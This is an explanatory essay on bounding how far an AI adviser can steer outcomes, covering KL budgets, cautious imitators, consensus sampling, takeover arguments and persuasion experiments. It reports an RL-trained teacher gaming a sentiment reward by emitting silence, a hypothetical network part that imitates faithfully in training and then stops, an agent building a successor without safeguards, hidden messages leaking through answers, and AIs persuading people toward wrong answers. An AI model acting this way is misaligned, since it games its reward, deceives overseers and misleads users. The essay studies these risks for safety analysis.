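With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, which the sentiment model scored as neutral, for a reward of 0.5 each time. The teacher also switched from double to single spacing to fit more of these rewards into the conversation. The first few silences used up much of the budget, but after that Mixtral assigned a high probability to more silence, so continuing used very little more of it. With 10 nats, the teacher moved towards the same strategy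 but followed it less consistently.

Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of conversations:

| Teachers compared | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral and 10 nats | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| Mixtral and 20 nats | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
| 10 nats and 20 nats | 10 nats, 82.3% | 10 nats, 85.7% |

The researchers then doubled the length of the conversations without changing the total budget, which halved the divergence per token. Silence was about as common as before with a budget of 10 nats and more common with 20. A low divergence per token therefore doesn't mean that the AI is behaving normally.

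Cohen and colleagues also argue that the teacher's behavior was farther from people's than from Mixtral's. A budget of 10 nats corresponds to a factor of e^10, or about 22,000, and they doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who keeps responding with silence. Their doubt is plausible, but they did not count such conversations.

The experiment was small, with three runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which was discarded because the AI had learned too little. It supports the claim that an AI needs only a few nats to redirect a model into simple behaviour that people rarely show. The theorem also relies on high-scoring plans usually being simple, which the experiment does not test. Both Mixtral and the judge are far behind current models, so the exact figures may not carry over.

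### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed repair is to use a more cautious imitator, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda had already designed in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021). The imitator keeps a set of plausible models of a person and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. When the models disagree, these probabilities add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, it asks the person to choose.

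Suppose two equally plausible models predict which supplier a purchasing expert would name:

| | Usual supplier | Another firm | H | Ask the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 90% | 10% | 0% | – |
| Model 2 | 80% | 15% | 5% | – |
| Average | 85% | 12.5% | 2.5% | – |
| Cautious imitator | 80% | 10% | 0% | 10% |

An AI that always names H is only 5.3 bits from the average but infinitely far from the cautious imitator. If the expert would never name H, as in Model 1, only the cautious imitator rules out such an AI.

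As long as the set includes the person's true policy, the imitator never overestimates how likely the person is to take any given action, so an AI's divergence from the person is no greater than its divergence from the imitator. The same is true of the worst-case ratio, so this repair works with either measure.

A parameter α controls which models stay in the set. A model stays if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and every more plausible model. If the true policy starts with weight w, it stays in the set permanently with probability at least 1 − α/w. For this bound to guarantee 99% confidence, α must be at most 1% of w.

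This caution requires someone to be available when the imitator requests help. In a toy example by Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, the imitator learned to recommend restaurants to a travel agency's fussy clients, starting with about half a million models of the agent. Over 32,768 steps, most of which needed no recommendation, it requested help an average of 487 times, and no client quit in any of the 20 runs.

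The proven limit on asking is much looser. The cubes of the probabilities of asking, added up over all time, come to at most

(number of actions) × (24/w + 12)/α³.

With eight suppliers, w = 10^-6 and α = 10^-8, this is about 2 × 10^32. Under this bound, the imitator could ask at every step for longer than any office will exist, although it must eventually ask less often.

The imitator also takes far too much computation to run except in toy cases, and its guarantee assumes that one of its models is exactly right about the person. Cohen and colleagues suggest approximating the imitator with a group of separately trained models, but they hesitate to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the group covers every relevant possibility.

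As with any human baseline, the AI also can't do much that people wouldn't do. A commenter on the paper's LessWrong discussion page, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, objected that we might reasonably reward an AI for curing malaria even if some of the steps would never have occurred to us. Cohen and colleagues accept part of this point and expect their approach to yield "decently-superhuman performance" at best.

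### Newer forms of caution

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) applies the caution to the AI's expectations about reward. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes a reward could be as low as −L. After a long run of good rewards, it sees little to gain and much to lose from trying anything new. If the total reward it expects falls too low, a trusted mentor takes over.

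They prove that the agent never causes an event before a mentor does if L is at least 2^(K + C), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event and C is a constant. Each extra bit in K doubles the required L. In Theorem 1, the AI could exploit the imitator's uncertainty about new situations, but here similar uncertainty makes the agent hand over control. However, this agent isn't computable either, it avoids both beneficial and harmful novelty, and it might build a successor that lacks the safeguard.

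*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) offers a method that works with existing models. It draws a candidate answer from one of several models at random and is more likely to accept it if even the models least likely to produce it give it a fair probability. After R rejected candidates, it gives no answer. If at least s of the models are safe, the risk is at most R times the average risk of the s safest, and the method works without identifying them. The unsafe models can at most choose among R drafts by safe ones, much like the adviser that chose among 16 human drafts, or block the answer.

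If two of three models are safe and have 20% of their probability in common, the method with R = 16 fails to answer at most 0.9^16 = 18.5% of the time. That is workable for short answers such as a supplier's name. With long texts, even two safe models may overlap so little that the method almost never answers.

A cautious reward model can also make it unnecessary to keep the AI close to the original model. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), an AI trained on an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one. When the reward model was designed not to overrate unfamiliar answers, the AI did better without the penalty, even though it ended up far from the original model. A large KL divergence is therefore not by itself evidence of bad behaviour.

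### The case that imitation itself is safe

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that an advanced AI trained only to imitate people would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they did, so an AI that took control and let humanity die out would be a very poor imitation, which training discourages. One weakness is that no human has ever had the option of total control, so the historical record can't show what people would do with it.

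Cohen and Hutter also answer six arguments for the opposite view. In one, *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (Krueger, 2019) suggests that a model trained to imitate human decisions may end up containing a planner, because acting optimally can be simpler to describe than acting as a human would. Cohen and Hutter reply that a model has to explain all of its data, and that people's actions are easy to tell apart from optimal ones. A theory in which people act like people almost everywhere but optimally in a few special situations is needlessly complicated.

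They are less certain about an argument that part of the network could develop its own goals, imitate people faithfully during training and stop afterwards. They think training would gradually remove such a part, because the network needs only the part that predicts people, but they concede that this depends on the network's design.

Theorem 1 is compatible with their reply to Krueger, even though its proof uses those same complicated theories, in which people act normally until some event and optimally afterwards. The reply concerns sampling from the imitator, while the theorem concerns optimizing within a KL budget relative to it. If such a theory takes 100 extra bits to describe, the imitator gives it a weight of about 2^−100, or one in 10^30, so someone who samples the imitator's answers will practically never see it, but an optimizer with a KL budget of 100 bits can follow it every time.

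How much selection is safe therefore depends on how many bits separate ordinary behaviour from harmful behaviour, and nobody knows how to measure that for a real model. In the Mixtral experiment, 29 bits were enough for near-total silence. If a harmful plan is 100 bits away from ordinary behaviour, choosing the best of 16 drafts from the model raises the plan's probability from 2^−100 to at most 2^−96.

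## Carrying a guarantee from one baseline to another

An analyst may have evidence about one baseline and need a claim about another. Counting bits limits how far an answer can steer an outcome compared with a random message. An office deciding whether to use an AI at all wants a comparison with no answer. A simple identity links the two:

risk with the adviser / no-answer risk

= (risk with the adviser / random-message risk) × (random-message risk / no-answer risk).

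### From random messages to no answer

The first factor on the right is at most 2^k. The second compares random advice with no advice, and the number of bits does not limit it. In the supplier example the second factor is 117.5, as with the stand-in. Consulting the adviser therefore makes H at most 8 × 117.5 = 940 times as likely to win, which is a bound of 3 + 6.9 = 9.9 bits. The actual factor is 800.

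A claim about consulting the AI therefore needs a separate limit on how much riskier random advice is than no advice. This increase in risk depends on how readily the office acts on a name it has not checked, and the office can change that. Suppose it vets every recommendation so thoroughly that H wins 0.2% of the time when recommended and 0.1% otherwise. Random advice is then 1.125 times as risky as no advice, and the limit on consulting the AI falls from 940 to 9.

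This second factor can be hard to measure. If E never happens in the record, we can't rule out a no-answer risk of zero, which would make the factor infinite.

Differences avoid this problem. If s is the no-answer risk and d is the extra risk that random advice adds to it, then

probability of E with the adviser ≤ 2^k × s + 2^k × d.

This holds even if s is zero. For the suppliers, the two terms are 0.008 and 0.932. Almost all of the ceiling comes from the office's willingness to act on an arbitrary name, so vetting recommendations would lower it far more than shortening the answers by one bit.

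Converting between two baselines is easier when both are distributions over messages, because the conversion doesn't depend on the response rule. P(m)/R(m) equals P(m)/Q(m) times Q(m)/R(m), so the worst-case ratio of P to R is at most the worst-case ratio of P to Q times that of Q to R. This is why the best of 16 expert drafts had a limit of 16 relative to experts and 1,600 relative to everyone. KL divergence has no such rule, as the example of the three coins showed. The rule also doesn't help when the baseline is silence, because the worst-case ratio is then infinite.

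### Mixed baselines

An analyst who can't settle on one baseline can mix several, as we did with silence and random names. Suppose the baseline uses Q with probability w and some other distribution the rest of the time. Every message then has at least w times its probability under Q, so a worst-case ratio of W against Q becomes at most W/w against the mixture. In bits, the bound rises by at most log2(1/w). Van Erven and Harremoës use this step in a proof, mixing in some of the uniform distribution to keep every divergence finite.

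The limit against a human baseline is infinite for any supplier that no human adviser would name. It becomes finite if 1/16 of the baseline's answers are instead drawn uniformly at random from the eight names. Each name then has a probability of at least 1/128, so the limit for any adviser is 128, or 7 bits (3 for the length of the answer and 4 for the weight of 1/16). The same baseline gives a much lower limit for an adviser that can only choose among 16 human drafts. Human answers make up 15/16 of the baseline, so that limit is 16 × 16/15 ≈ 17.1, less than a tenth of a bit above the limit against human answers alone.

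The mixture's risk is the weighted average of its components' risks, which here is 15/16 × 0.0356 + 1/16 × 0.1175 = 0.041. An adviser that names H has a steering factor of 19.6 against the mixture.

Mixing can't lower the ceiling on the probability of E that the analyst gets from Q alone. If b is the risk under Q and b′ the risk under the other component, the new ceiling is

(W/w) × (w × b + (1 − w) × b′) = W × b + W × b′ × (1 − w)/w,

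which is never below the old ceiling, W × b. With random names alone the ceiling for an arbitrary adviser was 0.94. With the mixture it is 5.2, which rules out nothing.

A mixture also takes on risk from its worst component, as Kalai and colleagues point out for averages of AI models. They compare the average with a distribution proportional to the median probability of each answer. The same applies to human advisers. Suppose two of three advisers name H 2% of the time and the office's usual supplier otherwise, and the third, who works for H, always names H. The average of the three names H 34.7% of the time, which gives a baseline risk of 0.29, so an AI that always names H has a steering factor of only 2.8. The median probability of naming H is 2%, which gives the original baseline risk of 0.0356 and a factor of 22.5.

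### A small factor at the price of a high baseline

The biased adviser makes the AI look harmless by raising the baseline risk. Requiring the baseline to cover every outcome, including E not occurring, limits how far the adviser can raise that risk.

Let B be a baseline that assigns probabilities to outcomes instead of to messages. We want the smallest factor F such that no message makes any outcome more than F times as likely as B does.

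1. For each outcome, find its highest probability under any message. This can't exceed F times the outcome's probability under B.
2. Add these inequalities over all outcomes. The probabilities under B add up to 1, so the sum of the highest probabilities is at most F.
3. Set F equal to that sum, and give each outcome a baseline probability equal to its highest probability divided by F. Every inequality in the first step then holds exactly, so no smaller factor is possible.

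In the supplier example, H wins with probability 0.8 if the adviser names H and loses with probability 0.98 if the adviser names another firm. The smallest factor is 0.8 + 0.98 = 1.78, or 0.83 bits. The baseline that achieves it gives H a 0.8/1.78 = 45% chance of winning.

The logarithm of this sum is the *maximal leakage* from the message to the outcome. Issa and colleagues use such a sum to bound how much a clue can help someone guess an unknown fact. Here the outcome is the clue and the message is the fact. If all eight names are equally likely, a blind guess is right one time in eight. Someone who learns whether H won can guess "H" after a win and another firm after a loss, which makes them right 1.78 times as often as a blind guess. Issa and colleagues also prove that the sum never exceeds the number of messages, so the best baseline over outcomes does at least as well as a random message.

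The sum depends on how finely we divide the outcomes. Suppose each of the eight firms, like H, wins with probability 0.8 if the adviser names it and 0.02 if the adviser names another firm. In the remaining 6% of cases, there is no award. If we treat each firm's win as a separate outcome, the sum is 8 × 0.8 + 0.06 = 6.46, and H's baseline probability falls to 12.4%.

The best baseline may not correspond to any way of choosing messages. Van Erven and Harremoës give an example that we can read as two messages and three outcomes. One message leads to the first or third outcome with equal probability, and the other leads to the second or third, also with equal probability. The baseline that gives each outcome a probability of 1/3 achieves the smallest factor, 1.5. No way of choosing between the messages produces this baseline, because the third outcome has a probability of 1/2 under both.

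They also prove that the largest factor under any other baseline equals the largest factor under the best baseline, 1.78 in our example, times the largest ratio of an outcome's probability under the best baseline to its probability under the other. When the other baseline is silence, that ratio is 449, because H wins 449 times as often under the best baseline as with no answer. The largest factor is therefore 1.78 × 449 = 800. The 1.78 reflects how much the messages differ in their effects, and the 449 results only from choosing silence as the baseline.

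Low leakage does not guarantee safety. If one message causes a disaster with probability 1/1,000 and the others never do, the sum is 1.001 and the leakage is 0.0014 bits, but the baseline risk is about 1/1,000, which may be intolerable. This is another reason to report the baseline risk along with any number of bits. "0.83 bits above a 45% risk" and "9.6 bits above a 0.1% risk" describe the same answer from the same adviser, and multiplying each risk by its factor gives 0.8 in both cases.

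### Repeated answers

Against a baseline that is random throughout, ten 3-bit answers can multiply the probability of E by up to 2^30, or about 1.07 billion. How much of this an adviser can use depends on the target. If the office makes ten independent purchases and the adviser always names H, we get:

| Target outcome | Random names throughout | H named every time | Steering factor |
|---|---|---|---|
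| H wins at least one contract | 71% | almost 100% | 1.4 |
| H wins all ten contracts | 1 in 2 billion | 10.7% | 214 million |

The same accumulation affects other limits on single answers. Kalai and colleagues prove that a hidden message in one answer from their consensus method can convey at most log2(R + 1) bits, where R is the number of candidates the method may try (4.1 bits for R = 16). They warn that leakage can build up over repeated calls.

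One could instead reset the baseline at each turn, keeping the conversation as the adviser has shaped it so far and replacing only the next answer with a random one. The limit is then 8 at every turn, however long the conversation lasts. Suppose the office will award a large contract after ten answers, and H's chance of winning it starts at 0.05%. Each of the adviser's answers doubles that chance, while a random answer leaves it unchanged on average, so the effect measured against the reset baseline is a factor of 2, or one bit, at every turn. By the end H's chance is 51%, 1,024 times what it would have been with random answers throughout.

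The turn-by-turn factors do contain the total, if the analyst measures each one by its effect on the final outcome. Let p(t) be the probability of E when the adviser sends the first t answers and the rest are random. Then

p(10)/p(0) = (p(1)/p(0)) × (p(2)/p(1)) × … × (p(10)/p(9)).

Each factor on the right is at most 8, but their product can reach 2^30, so it is a mistake to report the largest factor as the limit for the whole conversation.

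Researchers who design penalties on AI agents for changing the world have debated a similar choice, but their baselines have the agent do nothing instead of sending a random message. As we saw, a baseline in which the agent never acted gives it a reason to undo its own work. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) describes a *stepwise* baseline, which removes this incentive by keeping the agent's earlier actions and replacing only the latest one with doing nothing.

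But the stepwise version can miss delayed effects. To catch them, *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) adds a forecast of what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on, with and without its latest action. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) shows that this is not enough, using an example in which an agent's task requires it to open a door, which will later cause a vase to break. The forecast penalises the agent when it opens the door, but at the next step the new baseline already has the door open, so the agent gains nothing by closing it. The paper recommends running the baseline from the start. Naiff and Goel note that a forecast of limited length also leaves out any effect that arrives after it ends.

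A baseline that is random throughout is easier to justify for a safety bound than for a penalty. The agent has an incentive to undo useful work only if designers reward it for staying close to the baseline, and a bound involves no reward. The drawback is the amount of testing required. Certifying a 1% risk for ten 3-bit answers would take about 320 billion conversations without the event.

### An experiment with several comparison groups

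*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) measured several baselines in one experiment. The researchers gave 888 people a quiz of ten two-choice questions, which included trivia, questions with obviously fake alternatives, and short-term forecasts. Of the 888, 180 worked alone, 354 chatted with a human persuader, and 354 chatted with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. They paid quiz takers for correct answers and human persuaders for getting quiz takers to choose the assigned answer. Quiz takers knew that their partner could be a person or an AI and might not be helpful.

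Let E be a wrong answer. When the AI argued for the wrong answer, people chose it 44.9% of the time. The AI's effect depends on the comparison group:

| Comparison group | Wrong answers | Steering factor | Bits of steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human arguing for the wrong answer | 37.6% | 1.19 | 0.26 |
| AI arguing for a random answer | 31.3% | 1.44 | 0.52 |
| Working alone | 29.8% | 1.51 | 0.59 |
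| Human arguing for the right answer | 22.0% | 2.04 | 1.03 |
| AI arguing for the right answer | 17.6% | 2.55 | 1.35 |

The figure for a random answer is the average of the AI's two results, 44.9% and 17.6%, because the researchers assigned the direction by chance. If we treat the choice of direction as a one-bit message and the chat that follows as part of the response rule, the counting limit is a factor of 2. The factor of 1.44 against random directions is within this limit, as it must be, but the factor of 2.55 against an honest AI exceeds it.

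Here, changing the baseline from random advice to no advice barely changes the bound. Random-direction advice from the AI produced 1.05 times as many wrong answers as working alone, a difference that could be chance. An adviser that could choose only the direction of the AI's arguments could therefore make wrong answers at most about 2.1 times as common as they were without advice. With human persuaders, the rate of wrong answers averaged over the two directions was 29.8%, the same as for people working alone. The factor for this step was 117.5 in the supplier example because the office hardly ever chose H unless someone named it, whereas the quiz takers saw both answers and were already wrong 30% of the time without advice.

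The conversion factor can change with the AI and the questions. A follow-up used DeepSeek v3 and replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories. People were wrong 24.7% of the time alone, 42.2% when the AI misled them and 16.4% when it helped. Random-direction advice, which is equally likely to mislead or help, would therefore make people wrong 1.19 times as often as no advice. Misleading advice made them wrong 1.7 times as often.

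These figures come from quizzes where the AI was helpful about half the time, and an adviser that always misled people might have been less persuasive. Claude's success at arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, while its success with right answers didn't clearly change. Its overall lead over human persuaders started at about 13 percentage points and shrank by about one point per question. Because the response rule changed during the quiz, multiplying the average factor of 1.51 over ten questions doesn't give the effect of a whole session.

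*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment with newer models, which also used several comparison groups. AI systems argued for political positions, and people rated their agreement on a 100-point scale before and after. The AI systems raised agreement by about 12.9 points more than a chat on a neutral topic, 8.2 more than randomly recruited people, and 4.6 more than elite debaters, who had prepared in advance. Because these effects are differences, they can be converted from one baseline to another by addition. The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points more than the neutral chat, and adding the AI's 4.6-point lead over the debaters gives 12.9.

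The researchers then limited the AI to messages of about 55 words, down from 294, and made it reply at human speed. Its lead over debaters who had trained against it fell from 4.1 points to zero. But those debaters still moved people 9.7 points more than the neutral chat did, so the restricted AI also beat the neutral chat by roughly that much and kept most of its original influence.

Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed many of the participants again five to ten months later. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. The difference between the two effects had shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5, while the ratio of the AI's effect to the human one had risen from 1.8 to nearly five. The later ratio is very unreliable because the human effect was by then too small to distinguish from zero.
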